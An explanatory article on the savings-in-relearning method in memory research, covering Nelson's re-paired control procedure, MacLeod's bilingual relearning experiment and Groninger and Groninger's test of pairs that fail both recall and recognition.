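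According to Murre and Chessa's summary, Nelson listed problems with interpreting savings scores in 1985. These include the interval-scale objection, the large gains that beginners make simply by getting used to the task, and unreliability when material is learned to a criterion of one or two perfect trials, which Luh had already noticed in 1922.

A simple calculation shows how a perfect-trial criterion can cause this. Suppose someone has a 95 per cent chance of producing each of ten syllables correctly, independently of the others. They will get all ten right on about 60 per cent of attempts. If their knowledge stayed at that level, they would need three or more attempts for a single perfect recitation about one time in six, and an average of about four and a half attempts to produce two in a row. These extra attempts are due to chance, which affects the score twice, in the original learning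 and in the relearning.

As a remedy, Murre and Chessa suggest a lower criterion, such as 80 or 50 per cent correct. The same person would get at least eight syllables right on about 99 per cent of attempts, so chance would hardly affect when they stopped. However, more learners will already meet a lower criterion when they come back. In the invented table, for example, someone who had forgotten four of the ten words showed a saving of 100 per cent because the criterion was only five words.

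A savings score for a whole list also combines all its items, and lowering the criterion doesn't change that. If each of ten words takes six presentations to learn, the list takes 60. A month later, one person might still know five of the words perfectly and have lost the rest completely, so they need 30 presentations to relearn the list. Another might recall none of the words but need only three presentations for each, which also makes 30. Both score 50 per cent, although only the second has shown any memory that a recall test would miss.

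Groninger and Groninger cite Bahrick's *Relearning and the measurement of retention* (1967), among other works, on the problems of measuring savings in relearning trials. Interest in the method revived in the following decade. In *The Six R's of Remembering*, MacLeod (2013) credits the revival to Nelson, who compared how well people relearned forgotten items with how well they learned new ones, and to Kolers, who applied the method to a skill. Kolers had people read text in unusual orientations, such as upside down. A year after a single reading, they still showed memory for the text's form, although they did not consciously remember it.

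### Direct and indirect tests

MacLeod calls savings the first implicit measure of memory because a person can show savings without knowing that they have met the material before. However, a learner who shows savings may or may not be aware of having met it. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, instead proposed a classification based on the instructions people are given.

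In a direct test, the instructions refer to an event in the person's past, and success means showing knowledge of that event. Recall and recognition tests usually take this form, as in "Which of these words were on Monday's list?" In an indirect test, the instructions mention only the present task. The experimenter might ask people to complete a three-letter stem with the first word that comes to mind. People who recently studied a word that fits are more likely to give it. This change in performance is the evidence of memory, so an indirect test always needs a comparison with people who did not have the earlier experience or items that were not part of it.

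By this definition, relearning can be either a direct or an indirect test. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork count savings as indirect only on the assumption that the experimenter tells people to learn a list without indicating whether they have seen it before. Several of the best-known experiments do not meet that condition. Ebbinghaus and Dros knew that they were relearning old lists. Groninger and Groninger told people just before relearning that some pairs would be old and some new, which invited them to search for the old ones. The savings in these experiments are still real, but it is harder to claim that they arose without deliberate effort to remember.

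Someone given indirect instructions, which tell them only to learn a list, may still realise that they learned it last month. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork therefore used "direct" and "indirect" only for tests, and objected to using "explicit" and "implicit" both for tests and for the kinds of memory that supposedly lie behind them. An experimenter who calls relearning an implicit test and then cites savings as proof of implicit memory is relying on the label instead of evidence. Establishing whether the learner remembered the earlier session requires separate evidence, such as the learner's report.

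### What a difference between tests can establish

Suppose a person can neither recall QUEEN when shown 17 nor recognise it, but relearns the pair faster than a comparable new one. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork draw the minimal conclusion from such results that the two kinds of measure can reveal different aspects of how memory works. They add that measures of changed behaviour are better suited than traditional tests to supporting Ebbinghaus's claim that experiences persist without returning to consciousness.

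A single memory trace could produce savings without recall or recognition if the tests make different demands, so this result does not show that the person has two memories of the pair, one conscious and one unconscious. For example, if recall requires a trace strength of 0.6, recognition requires 0.4, and any strength above zero speeds up relearning, a person with a trace of strength 0.3 would fail to recall or recognize the pair but would still relearn it faster.

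If the tests differ only in how strong a trace they require, as this explanation holds, anyone who passes the harder test should also pass the easier one. This prediction fails for recall and recognition. *When is recall higher than recognition?* describes an experiment in which 16 students sometimes failed to recognise items that they could recall. Earlier experiments had also found recall ahead of recognition, but they had limited the time for each recognition answer, while these students had as long as they liked. So recognition is not simply an easier version of recall. Both tests may still depend on a single trace, which some cues reach and others do not.

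A difference between two tests is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same test. People occasionally miss an item and then produce it minutes later, so Groninger and Groninger ran their cued recall test twice before treating a pair as unrecallable. Testing can also alter the memory. They chose the matching sheet rather than showing 17 beside QUEEN and a few wrong nouns, because that might have strengthened the old link and given the pair an advantage in relearning that did not come from the original session.

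Relearning depends on the other tests, because the experimenter needs some test to find out what people have relearned. In experiments from 1988 that MacLeod recounts, people relearned words and pictures they had forgotten. They then did better on these old items than on new ones in a recall test, but not in a recognition test. MacLeod suggested that relearning might help people retrieve items as well as store them, since recognition seems to require less retrieval. Alternatively, recognition right after study may have been too easy for old and new items to differ. Groninger and Groninger found an advantage for old items on a recognition test after people relearned number–noun pairs, so the lack of an advantage on one such test is weak evidence that nothing of the old items had survived.

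## Separating memory for an item from general practice

A savings score compares relearning with first learning, so it counts any general improvement at learning lists in between as memory for the old list. Suppose someone takes 20 trials to learn a list. Some weeks and several lists later, they learn a new list of equal difficulty in 14 trials and relearn the first in 10. Their savings score is (20 − 10) / 20, or 50 per cent. But six of the ten trials saved come from being better at the task, since they also learned the new list in six fewer trials. The other four are specific to the old list. With the new list as the baseline, the saving is (14 − 10) / 14, or about 29 per cent.

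If relearning had also taken 14 trials, the savings score would have been 30 per cent, with no evidence that the learner remembered any of the first list. The score can also understate what a learner remembers. A learner who has slowed down, as Dros did, might need 24 trials for a new list and 20 to relearn the old one. The savings score would then be zero, although having learned the old list before saved four of the 24 trials.

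The single-strength theory gives a reason for dividing by the time the new list takes. Call that time Ln, and suppose that the learner now gains strength at a new rate, ν′. The criterion demands a strength of ν′Ln, of which a fraction f(t) survives from the first learning. Relearning supplies the rest:

f(t)·ν′Ln + ν′Lt = ν′Ln

f(t) = (Ln − Lt) / Ln

This is 4/14 in the first example. The derivation still assumes that strength grows steadily within each session, but it no longer assumes that the rate is the same in both.

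An experimenter can make the old and new lists equally hard, on average, by giving half the people list A as the old list and list B as the new one, and swapping the lists for the other half. Studies of other kinds of relearning need a similar comparison. For instance, an adoptee who quickly relearns the sounds of a birth language might just be good at learning speech sounds.

### Learning to learn and warm-up

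Learning to learn is a lasting improvement at a kind of task, and it helps with new material as well as old. Monkeys show it when they have to choose between two objects, one of which hides a reward. At first they choose wrongly on the second trial of 50 per cent of new problems. After a few hundred problems they do so on 10 per cent or fewer, even though the features that marked the right object in one problem may not mark it in the next.

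Postman, Burns and Hasher (1970), in *Studies of learning to learn*, looked for the same effect in people who memorised lists. During training, one group saw each list in a new random order on every trial. Two other groups saw it in a constant order, and one of these could recall the items freely while the other had to recall them in sequence. People learned the lists faster when the order stayed constant, but practice improved performance by similar amounts in all three groups. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an easier procedure will prevent improvement from practice.

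Warm-up is a short-lived improvement that comes from settling into a task. It can inflate savings if someone learns a list at the start of one session and relearns it in the middle of another. According to Raffetto, in *Response and Associative Learning in Warmup*, people improve more from list to list within a session than between sessions. Earlier investigators, including Leland Thune in 1950, had attributed the improvement within a session to temporary changes in posture and attention. They regarded learning to learn as a separate, more permanent change in how people form associations.

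Raffetto doubted this explanation because warm-up did not always occur. Several investigators had failed to find it when people freely recalled lists of words, though he and a colleague did find it with trigrams (strings of three letters). He proposed that warm-up helps only when people have to join things together, such as the letters of an unfamiliar string or the two halves of a pair.

He tested this in three experiments that split learning into two stages, first learning the items and then learning how they were connected. With trigrams, he predicted warm-up in both stages, whether people learned pairs or a sequence. With a sequence of words, he predicted it only in the second stage, because a word is already a familiar unit. The results matched all his predictions. He concluded that changes in posture and attention are unimportant in verbal learning, and that warm-up and learning to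 learn are probably the same process.

The first conclusion has better support than the second. If people were merely becoming more attentive, they should also have got better at learning words. But two processes could both help people form connections and still differ in how long they last. How long an improvement lasts matters more for measuring savings than its cause does, because a lasting improvement affects every later session, while a temporary one depends on what the person did just beforehand.

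### What a practice phase can and cannot do

Ebbinghaus dealt with learning to learn by practising until he stopped improving. Dros learned 33 practice lists for the same purpose. Murre and Dros report that he relearned each of the first 14 after 20 minutes and learned the other 19 only once.

Radossawljewitsch gave his subjects no practice phase in his early replication, and he tested the retention intervals in order. His subjects learned all the lists for the five-minute interval in the first few days, then those for the 20-minute interval, and so on. They took longer to learn the early lists because they were still getting used to the task, and Murre and Dros think this probably affected the shape of his forgetting curve. A difference between his five-minute and 20-minute scores could reflect forgetting, practice or both.

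A practice phase removes the effect of learning to learn only if improvement has stopped by the end of it. It is less effective against warm-up, which fades between sessions, and does not correct for later changes such as Dros's gradual slowing. It also requires unusual patience, since Dros's practice lists came to 264 rows of syllables.

MacLeod (1976), in *Bilingual Episodic Memory*, used much less practice. Before people learned the main list, he gave them a practice list of four pairs, each a vowel and a consonant. When they returned five weeks later, he gave them a practice list again to remind them of the procedure and reduce warm-up effects on the main list. Four pairs are unlikely to bring anyone to the limit of their skill, so he relied on comparing old and new items within the second session to account for any remaining improvement.

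### Familiarity with the cues and responses

Comparing an old list with a wholly new one is still uneven, because the person has seen only the old list's items before. To relearn the pair 17 and QUEEN, someone has to recognise the number, think of QUEEN as a possible answer and connect the two. They might have completely forgotten the connection and still relearn the pair faster than a new one, because QUEEN comes to mind easily as one of the words in the experiment.

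People forget the items in a pair as well as the connection between them. *Closed-loop theory and long-term retention* (1971) reports an experiment in which undergraduates learned 12 pairs of consonant–vowel–consonant strings and took retention tests two days or two weeks later. Some of their forgetting occurred because they had become less able to recognise the cues and the responses. If people can lose this knowledge, they can also keep some of it, which could help them relearn a pair whose connection they have forgotten.

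The effect of familiarity is harder to predict. Some experiments in the 1950s and 1960s found that people learned pairs faster if they had been familiarised with the cues beforehand, while others found that it made no difference or even slowed learning. Experimenters therefore can't estimate the benefit and subtract it, so they have to use control items that are equally familiar.

### Nelson's re-paired control

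In 1971, the psychologist Thomas Nelson met this requirement with a procedure, described by Groninger and Groninger, that built new pairs out of forgotten ones.

1. A person learns a list of number–noun pairs by alternating between study and test. The experimenter does not mention any later memory test, which gives the person no reason to rehearse the pairs at home.
2. Several weeks later, the person returns, sees each number and tries to produce its noun, taking as long as they like. This identifies the pairs they cannot recall.
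3. The experimenter keeps some of the failed pairs as they were and randomly re-pairs the numbers and nouns of the others. The kept pairs are the old items and the recombined ones are the re-paired control.
4. The person studies the resulting list once.
5. The person takes another cued recall test, and the experimenter compares how many old and re-paired items they get right.

If the failed pairs are 44–BOOK, 17–DOCTOR, 96–CHAIR and 95–CAMP, the experimenter might keep 17–DOCTOR and 95–CAMP and change the other two to 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. The person has seen every number and noun before, so only the connections in the last two pairs are new. Re-pairing controls for familiarity with cues and responses.

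The same person studies both kinds of pair in the same session, so learning to learn and warm-up help the re-paired items as much as the unchanged pairs, and neither can explain a difference between them. The single study trial gives both kinds the same amount of relearning and avoids a perfect-trial criterion, which learners can reach early or late by chance. Excluding the pairs the person recalled prevents conscious memory of them from producing the difference.

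Groninger and Groninger, who later used a version of this procedure, never combined items from remembered and forgotten pairs when they made new pairs. If someone remembered 40–SHIP but had forgotten 26–MONEY, their memory of 40–SHIP might interfere with learning 26–SHIP, which would give the forgotten pairs that stayed intact an unfair advantage.

The relearning advantage is the difference, in percentage points, between recall of old and control items after the same amount of relearning. If people recall 60 per cent of the old pairs and 40 per cent of the re-paired ones, the advantage is 20 points. This is not a 20 per cent saving in work, because nobody has measured how many trials either kind of pair would take to reach a criterion.

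### What Nelson and MacLeod found

Nelson found that people relearned the original pairs more easily, even though they had just failed to recall them. As MacLeod explains with the pair 56–CAR, someone who can't produce CAR when shown 56 will still learn that pair more easily than 56 paired with any other word. Something specific to the forgotten pair therefore made relearning easier.

Nelson then tested what the remaining memory contained by pairing the old number with a new word related to the forgotten one. If part of the meaning of CAR had survived, a related word might also be easier to learn with 56. In his second 1971 experiment, neither synonyms nor antonyms gave a reliable advantage. Later work by Nelson and a colleague, which MacLeod summarises, found an advantage for the name of the category (VEHICLE) and for a member of it (BUICK), but again none for a synonym (AUTO). Every condition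 kept the old number, so familiarity with the number can't explain why some words were easier to learn than others. An advantage for BUICK but not AUTO is odd, though failing to find an advantage is weaker evidence than finding one.

MacLeod's own experiment shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-three students of French learned 20 number-word pairs, half with English words and half with French, until they got the whole list right on a single test. MacLeod took precautions to make them less likely to expect a memory test, which seem to have worked at least in part. Five weeks later, they recalled 36 per cent of the words, counting translations as correct. They then studied the 20 numbers once more, this time with words all in one language, and counted backwards for 32 seconds before the test. The table gives the results for the pairs they had failed to recall.

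| Word now paired with the number | Recalled after one study trial (%) |
|---|---|
| The same word | 70 |
| A translation of the old word | 59 |
| A new word in the original language | 34 |
| A new word in the other language | 41 |

Relearning the same word had a 36-point advantage over learning a new one in the same language. Performance differed reliably with a change of meaning but not with a change of language. MacLeod concluded that people mostly retained the meaning of the word from a forgotten pair, and little about its language.

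MacLeod used new words rather than re-paired ones as controls, so familiarity could have contributed to the 36 points. But familiarity with the printed word can't explain why people learned translations much better than unrelated words, since someone who had learned DRAPEAU five weeks earlier had not seen FLAG in the experiment before studying it. Having recently thought about flags might explain it. A re-paired control would rule out both explanations, because its words and their meanings are as familiar as those of the old pairs.

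### Interference from the old pairs

Re-pairing could make the control pairs harder to learn. If a person keeps a weak connection between 96 and CHAIR, it could slow them down when learning 96–BOOK. Part of the old pairs' advantage would then come from the harder control pairs.

Suppose people would learn 40 per cent of neutral pairs in one trial, and that surviving connections raise this to 50 per cent for old pairs and lower it to 30 per cent for re-paired ones. The relearning advantage of old pairs over re-paired ones would then be 20 points, although the surviving connections helped by only 10. This exaggeration doesn't undermine the conclusion that something survived, because a connection that has vanished can't interfere with a new one.

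MacLeod's data provide an indirect check on whether old connections interfere. If they do, people should have particular trouble learning a new word for a number whose old word they still remember. They learned 46 per cent of such words when the language stayed the same and 36 per cent when it changed. For numbers whose old words they had forgotten, the figures were 34 and 41 per cent. Remembering the old word therefore did no obvious harm.

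The check has two weaknesses. First, people who remember more pairs tend to learn faster, and in this experiment those who learned the list in fewer trials did recall more of it later. Their general ability could have hidden some interference. Second, MacLeod used new words that had no earlier partner in the experiment, whereas both the number and the noun in a re-paired item had previously been paired with something else. Re-pairing could therefore cause interference that his check would not detect.

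An experimenter could measure interference by adding a third kind of control pair, made from numbers and nouns that people had seen equally often in the first session but never in pairs. The experimenter could then compare old pairs with these neutral ones to measure how much the old connections help, and compare neutral pairs with re-paired items to measure how much they hinder.

### Hard pairs and failed tests

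The pairs that people fail to recall are probably harder than average, so comparing them with entirely new pairs would make savings harder to detect. Re-pairing deals with much of this problem, because a number or noun that is hard to remember is as likely to end up in a control pair as in an old one. People who forget a lot contribute more pairs of both kinds, so differences between learners needn't favour either.

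However, some of the difficulty may lie in the combination. Groninger and Groninger give the example of 49–MONEY, which a person might remember by thinking of the gold rush of 1849. People are less likely to fail on pairs with such a link. When an experimenter shuffles the failed pairs, some new combinations will happen to have good links, so the re-paired items may be slightly easier than the old ones. This bias would make the relearning advantage too small, so an experimenter would be less likely to conclude wrongly that a memory survived.

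Temporary lapses create the opposite bias. Someone may fail to produce DOCTOR when shown 17 and then think of it a few minutes later without help. If the experimenter has already classed the pair as forgotten, this recovery will look like rapid relearning.

Such recoveries can be common. In *Spontaneous remembering after recall failure* (1974), people learned lists of 20 words, and the experimenter stopped presenting each word once they had recalled it. Most of the words they later missed came back on a subsequent attempt. These people were still learning, and lapses seem to make up a smaller share of failures after a longer wait. Over the repeated tests in *Closed-loop theory and long-term retention*, people recovered 41 per cent of the responses they had missed after two days and 21 per cent of those missed after two weeks.

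MacLeod's second recall test gives a similar figure for five weeks. After relearning, he asked people for the original words again, including those that unrelated new words had replaced in the second session. People hadn't restudied the replaced words, but they now produced 18 to 20 per cent of the ones they had missed earlier, if translations count as correct.

These figures can be used to estimate how much lapses could contribute to MacLeod's result. If 20 per cent of the missed pairs were lapses, people might have got all of these right after the study trial. If they had no memory of the rest, and learned them at the 34 per cent rate for new words in the same language, they would recall 20 + 0.8 × 34, or about 47 per cent of the old pairs. That is an advantage of 13 points, compared with the 36 he found. Lapses would have to make up about 55 per cent of the failures to explain all 36 points.

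Studying a competing word may have kept people from recalling some old words, so 20 per cent could be too low, but lapses could account for the whole advantage only if it were far too low. Still, 13 points is a substantial error, which a repeated recall test like Groninger and Groninger's would reduce. Even a second failure to recall a pair doesn't show that the person would fail to recognise it, so some experiments add a recognition test before relearning begins.

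## Relearning pairs that fail both recall and recognition

Nelson extended his procedure by adding a recognition test to the recall test that people took before relearning. In an experiment he published in 1978, people memorised number–word pairs and came back four weeks later. They relearned the pairs they had failed on both tests more easily than they learned new ones. MacLeod also cites Nelson's 1971 report of a study of unrecognised pairs.

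Schacter considered the 1978 experiment the most direct evidence that savings can be entirely implicit. Few of the many earlier studies had examined whether people used conscious memories of the first session while relearning, so it was unclear what those studies showed about implicit memory.

A failed recognition test shows only that someone didn't recognise the pair at that moment. They might remember it a few minutes later, when they have time to study the number and word together. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork warn against ruling out such cases by definition, since people can become aware of a past event without trying to retrieve it. To exclude them, an experimenter would have to ask people about each pair as they relearned it. Without such reports, savings for unrecognised pairs is better evidence that relearning is a sensitive test of memory than that the memory is unconscious.

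Groninger and Groninger doubted even the sensitivity result, because Nelson's procedure favoured relearning. His subjects learned the pairs by cued recall, and he measured savings by cued recall too, but they had not practised the recognition test. Jacoby had found that people do better on the kind of test they expect, so some pairs may have failed recognition only because the subjects had prepared for recall.

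### An experiment designed to favour recognition

Groninger and Groninger reversed this bias by having people learn through recognition. If relearning still revealed memories that a recognition test had missed, the kind of practice could not explain the difference.

The subjects were 35 psychology students, who each learned 20 pairs of a number and a noun. The numbers had few obvious associations, and the nouns were common and easy to picture. The students saw each pair for five seconds, then read out numbers for 20 seconds so that they could not hold the last few pairs in mind. Next they saw each number with five nouns and had eight seconds to choose the right one. A pair dropped out of the list once a student had chosen its noun correctly without guessing. Afterwards the students took a reasoning test, supposedly the second of four, which gave them a reason to come back that had nothing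 to do with memory.

The students returned two, three or four weeks later. They went through the numbers twice, trying to recall each noun without a time limit, and then matched all the numbers and nouns on a sheet. The experimenter sorted each student's pairs into those recalled, those recognised but not recalled, and those neither recalled nor recognised. About half the pairs in each group stayed the same. The experimenter re-paired the remaining numbers and nouns within each group to serve as controls. The students studied the new list once and took three tests: cued recall with eight seconds per pair, cued recall without a time limit, and another matching sheet.

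The students failed to recall between 81 and 86 per cent of the pairs they had learned. This percentage did not differ meaningfully between the three intervals, so Groninger and Groninger combined the groups. Of the 700 pairs in the experiment, students could neither recall nor recognise 497, and they recognised but could not recall another 84. The table gives the percentage of pairs that students got right after one study trial.

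| Earlier result | Test after relearning | Old pairs (%) | Re-paired (%) | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed both tests | Timed recall | 38.3 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Failed both tests | Untimed recall | 38.3 | 31.3 | 7.0 |
| Failed both tests | Recognition | 46.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Failed recall only | Timed recall | 60.0 | 27.3 | 32.7 |
| Failed recall only | Untimed recall | 65.0 | 40.9 | 24.1 |
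| Failed recall only | Recognition | 62.5 | 43.2 | 19.3 |

Old pairs did better than re-paired ones in every row. For the pairs that had failed both tests, the difference is clear in timed recall and in recognition, but borderline in untimed recall. If old pairs had no real advantage, a difference of 7 points or more in their favour would still occur about one time in 20. This one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting equally large differences in either direction would double the figure to one in ten.

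These calculations also pool the pairs from all 35 students and treat them as independent. Each student contributed about 14 of the pairs that failed both tests, so the pairs are not independent, and a few unusual students could distort the total. Groninger and Groninger therefore calculated a separate score for each student and tested whether the average differed from zero. It did on all three tests, including untimed recall, so the result does not depend on pooling.

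The advantage was smaller in untimed recall because the students improved on the re-paired items. They recalled 95 of the 248 old pairs on each recall test, but went from 63 to 78 of the 249 re-paired ones when they had more time. The surviving memory may mainly have made the right word come to mind faster. However, the untimed test always came second, so the students also had a second try at every pair.

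Another possible problem was that a student might invent a wrong pair on the matching sheet, such as 96–BOOK, and then meet it again as a re-paired item, which would have given the control pairs a boost. This happened for 1.7 per cent of items, and students recalled these no more often than other re-paired items.

Groninger and Groninger concluded that their results gave "unequivocal support" to Nelson's claim that savings is more sensitive than recognition. The experiment supports this claim, but it favoured recognition less than they intended. The students had practised choosing one noun from five, while the test that classified their pairs required them to match 20 numbers with 20 nouns. Matching is harder, and one mistake can cause another, because a student who gives QUEEN to the wrong number no longer has it for the right one. The experiment shows that relearning can reveal memories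 that this recognition test missed, but some of the 497 pairs would probably have passed the five-choice test.

### What survives of a forgotten pair

Most of the evidence about what people retain comes from pairs that failed recall only. In MacLeod's experiment with students of French, people mostly retained the meaning of forgotten words and little about their language. In 2013, MacLeod wrote that people relearned identical and translated pairs equally well, but the scores were 70 and 59 per cent, so that claim is too strong. With 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from keeping the same language.

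When people could still recall a word, they nearly always gave it in the right language. Before relearning, they recalled 36 per cent of the words if translations counted as correct and 33 per cent if they did not. Some parts of a forgotten pair therefore seem to disappear before others, rather than the whole memory fading evenly. MacLeod mentions a suggestion by Liepmann and Saegert that memory stores the language of a word as a separate tag, which people lose sooner than the word itself.

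MacLeod designed the experiment to decide between two theories of bilingual memory. In one, HORSE and CHEVAL are synonyms with separate but similar meanings in memory; in the other, both words lead to a single concept that belongs to neither language. Nelson had repeatedly found no savings when he replaced a forgotten word with a synonym, so MacLeod reasoned that savings for a translation would favour the shared concept. This argument depends on treating Nelson's null results as evidence that synonyms give no savings.

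The same doubt applies to associates, words that people commonly connect with the forgotten one. Nelson and Fehling found no reliable savings for these either. Nelson published more work on savings with Fehling and Moore-Glascock in 1979. MacLeod credits Nelson's research as a whole with showing savings for the sound of words as well as their meaning.

Savings also extends beyond number–word pairs. In the experiments MacLeod published in 1988, people showed savings for words, line drawings and more complex photographs that they had failed to recognise. This supports Nelson's finding, although the savings appeared only when a recall test followed relearning.

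People sometimes have a sense of what they will be able to relearn. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. When people couldn't recall an answer, they judged how likely they were to recognise it, compared with the answers to other questions they had missed. These judgments predicted how well they later relearned the answers.

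In another experiment in the same paper, the missing answer flashed on a screen, for about 27 milliseconds on average at first and about 4 milliseconds longer each time, until the person could read it. People needed slightly fewer flashes to read answers they had felt they knew, though the correlation was weak (−0.16). A memory that fails a recall test may therefore still produce a feeling of knowing. These answers had not failed a recognition test, so the experiments do not show whether the same is true of unrecognised material.

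### A weak trace or a lost connection

Groninger and Groninger offered two explanations for the advantage. The first is that the old pair has left a subthreshold trace, and studying the pair again adds to it. Nelson called this process concatenation, a term from measurement theory. Nelson and colleagues compared it to adding a 2-gram weight to a 3-gram weight to get 5 grams.

As an invented example, suppose that people need a memory trace of strength 5 to recall a word and 3 to recognise it, and that one study trial adds 3. An old pair with a remaining strength of 2 fails both tests, but one more trial raises it to 5, so the person can now recall it. A re-paired item starts at 0 and reaches only 3, which is too weak for recall. In practice the gain would vary from pair to pair, which is why people recall some re-paired items and miss some old ones.

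Pairs that students had recognised but not recalled showed a larger advantage, which Groninger and Groninger took as support for this account. These pairs presumably had stronger traces, so one more trial should lift more of them over the threshold. But the evidence is weak, because only 84 pairs fell into this group. Their advantage in timed recall was about 20 points larger than that of the unrecognised pairs. A rough calculation, treating the pairs as independent, gives a standard error of 11 points for this difference, so chance could plausibly explain it.

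Nelson and colleagues called relearning only "concatenation-like" because performance does not add up as weights do. The underlying memory strengths might still add up, but nobody knows how strength translates into correct answers. A 13-point gain in recall therefore doesn't show how strong the old traces were.

The idea that memories too weak to reach consciousness can still affect people is much older than these experiments. Schacter credits it to four writers, from the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in 1704 to the psychiatrist Morton Prince in 1914. One of the four, the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff, studied patients with severe amnesia. One patient had first encountered Korsakoff's electric shock apparatus during his illness and did not remember receiving shocks. But when Korsakoff showed him the apparatus's case, the patient said that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify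 him. Korsakoff inferred that the shocks had left weak traces.

Schacter thought later experiments gave grounds for rejecting this view, at least as a general theory of implicit memory. In one of them, from 1970, Winnick and Daniel had people either read a word or produce it from a picture or a definition. People later recalled more of the words they had produced, but only the words they had read became easier to identify when flashed briefly on a screen. If both tests depended on the strength of the same memory trace, the kind of study that built the stronger trace should have led to better results on both.

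This experiment tested the identification of flashed words, so it doesn't refute a strength theory of relearning, but it does create a difficulty for Nelson's version. Nelson and colleagues held that relearning and identification assess memory in the same basic way, since both present the answer and so can add to whatever memory remains. If they are right, and identification draws on different information from recall, relearning may do so too. A pair that people fail to recall but relearn quickly might then have a different kind of trace, not just a weaker one.

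The other explanation Groninger and Groninger proposed is that relearning brings back the idea a student first used to connect the number and noun, such as the gold rush for 49–MONEY. Weeks later, the number 49 alone does not bring the gold rush to mind. The matching sheet does little to help, because the other nouns interfere and the student may not search for long. During relearning, the student sees 49 and MONEY together, tries to connect them as in the first session, and thinks of the gold rush again.

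They preferred to add this account to the first one, which they considered basically descriptive because it does not explain how a trace gains strength. In support, they cited experiments by Smith and others in which people recalled more when they returned to the original surroundings or imagined being there. They thought returning to the original task might work similarly.

A student might also think of the gold rush without help from memory, simply because 49 and MONEY suggest it. That was equally possible in the first session, and the re-paired items offer the same chance of finding a good connection. The old pairs can therefore have an advantage only if something about the first session makes the connecting idea easier to find or use the second time. This explanation also requires a lasting trace, but it accounts for the earlier test failures differently. The memory of the gold rush may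 have been strong but impossible to retrieve from the number alone.

MacLeod's bilingual experiment allows a partial check on this kind of explanation. Someone who had forgotten that 48 went with DRAPEAU, and now studied 48–FLAG, might have remembered DRAPEAU and translated it. If so, savings should appear only when the person can recall the original word again. After the relearning test, MacLeod asked people for the original words again, and analysed the pairs whose original words they could recall separately from the rest. He found savings for meaning in both sets. Meaning accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in relearning when people recalled the original word, but only 6 per cent when they did not.

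So people do not have to retrieve the old word to benefit from having learned it, though they benefit much more when they do. The check is imperfect, because someone might have thought of DRAPEAU while studying FLAG and forgotten it again before the final test. It also tests only whether people remembered the old word, and they could have remembered a connecting idea, such as the gold rush, without it.

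### How a fallible test could produce the effect

Both explanations assume a problem with the memory of unrecognised pairs, either a trace too weak to recognise or a connection that the test could not access. The students may instead have had recognisable memories and made mistakes on the test.

Guessing is only one source of error in recognition tests. According to Nelson and colleagues, people can also differ in how similar they find the wrong options to the right answer, in ways an experimenter can't fully predict. So people will fail the test on some pairs they remember and pass it on some they have forgotten.

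Suppose 100 pairs have failed recall, and 40 of them have left equally strong traces while the other 60 have left none. The recognition test detects a trace 70 per cent of the time, and people guess 5 per cent of the other pairs correctly.

| | Trace survives | No trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Missed | 12 | 57 | 69 |

The 69 missed pairs include 12 that have left some trace in memory. If people recall 75 per cent of the pairs with a trace and 25 per cent of those without after one study trial, they would recall 9 of the 12 and about 14 of the other 57, or 34 per cent of the 69. They would recall 25 per cent of the re-paired items, giving the missed pairs an advantage of about 9 percentage points.

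That is similar to the advantages in the 1980 experiment, although no trace in the example is too weak to recognise. The example also produces a larger advantage for the recognised pairs, about 45 points, because nearly all of them have a trace. The result that Groninger and Groninger took as support for concatenation would therefore occur even if all traces were equally strong and people overlooked some of them.

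Their data give a rough idea of how fallible the test would have to be. In timed recall, the recognised pairs had an advantage of 32.7 points. Suppose that all 84 of these pairs had a trace, and that a missed pair with a trace would benefit just as much. For the missed pairs to have an average advantage of 13.0 points, about 40 per cent of them (198 of 497) must have had a trace. The recognition test would then have detected 84 of the 282 traces, or 30 per cent.

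Random matching gives one correct pair on average, however many pairs are left, so the 35 students would have matched about 35 of the 84 by luck. Allowing for this reduces the detection rate to about a quarter. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few recognised pairs, but it suggests that the recognition test was insensitive and that occasional slips don't explain the misses. The students would have had to miss most of the traces that remained after they failed to recall the words. This supports the claim that relearning was the more sensitive measure in this experiment, but it leaves open whether the missed traces were weaker than the others.

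On either account, the students retained information that the recognition test did not detect. Old pairs differed from re-paired ones only in that the student had once learned that number with that noun, so some memory of the connection must have survived for at least some of the missed pairs. The result does not show that a student would have failed every possible recognition test on any particular pair, and an average advantage can't show which pairs had left a trace.

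A similar dispute arose over people with prosopagnosia, a disorder that impairs face recognition. Some patients learn the correct names for faces they once knew more easily than incorrect names, even though they do not seem to recognise the faces. Some researchers inferred that these patients recognise faces normally without being aware of it. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for "Covert Recognition" in Prosopagnosia* points out that the savings may also be consistent with damage to face recognition itself, because a damaged system could retain enough information to help with relearning but too little to identify a face. As with the forgotten pairs, savings shows that some information survives, but not that an intact memory is hidden from consciousness.

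Evidence that the quality of first learning affects later savings does not settle the matter either. In *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations*, people learned the locations of pictures, some of them for a reward. Among the locations they later failed to recall, they relearned the rewarded ones better. The reward might have left stronger traces that were still too weak for recall, or it might have left traces for more of the pictures, some of which people happened to miss on the test.

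Repeating the recognition test before relearning would help to separate these possibilities. In the invented example, if a second test had the same error rates, about 58 pairs would fail both times, and fewer than 4 of them would have a trace. The advantage of the failed pairs would fall from about 9 points to 3, and to about 1 after a third test. If the missed traces were too weak to recognise, those pairs would keep failing and the advantage would persist. Groninger and Groninger repeated their recall test for a similar reason but gave the recognition test only once. Repeating the recognition test also has drawbacks, since people may make the same wrong match every time and each attempt could alter the memory.

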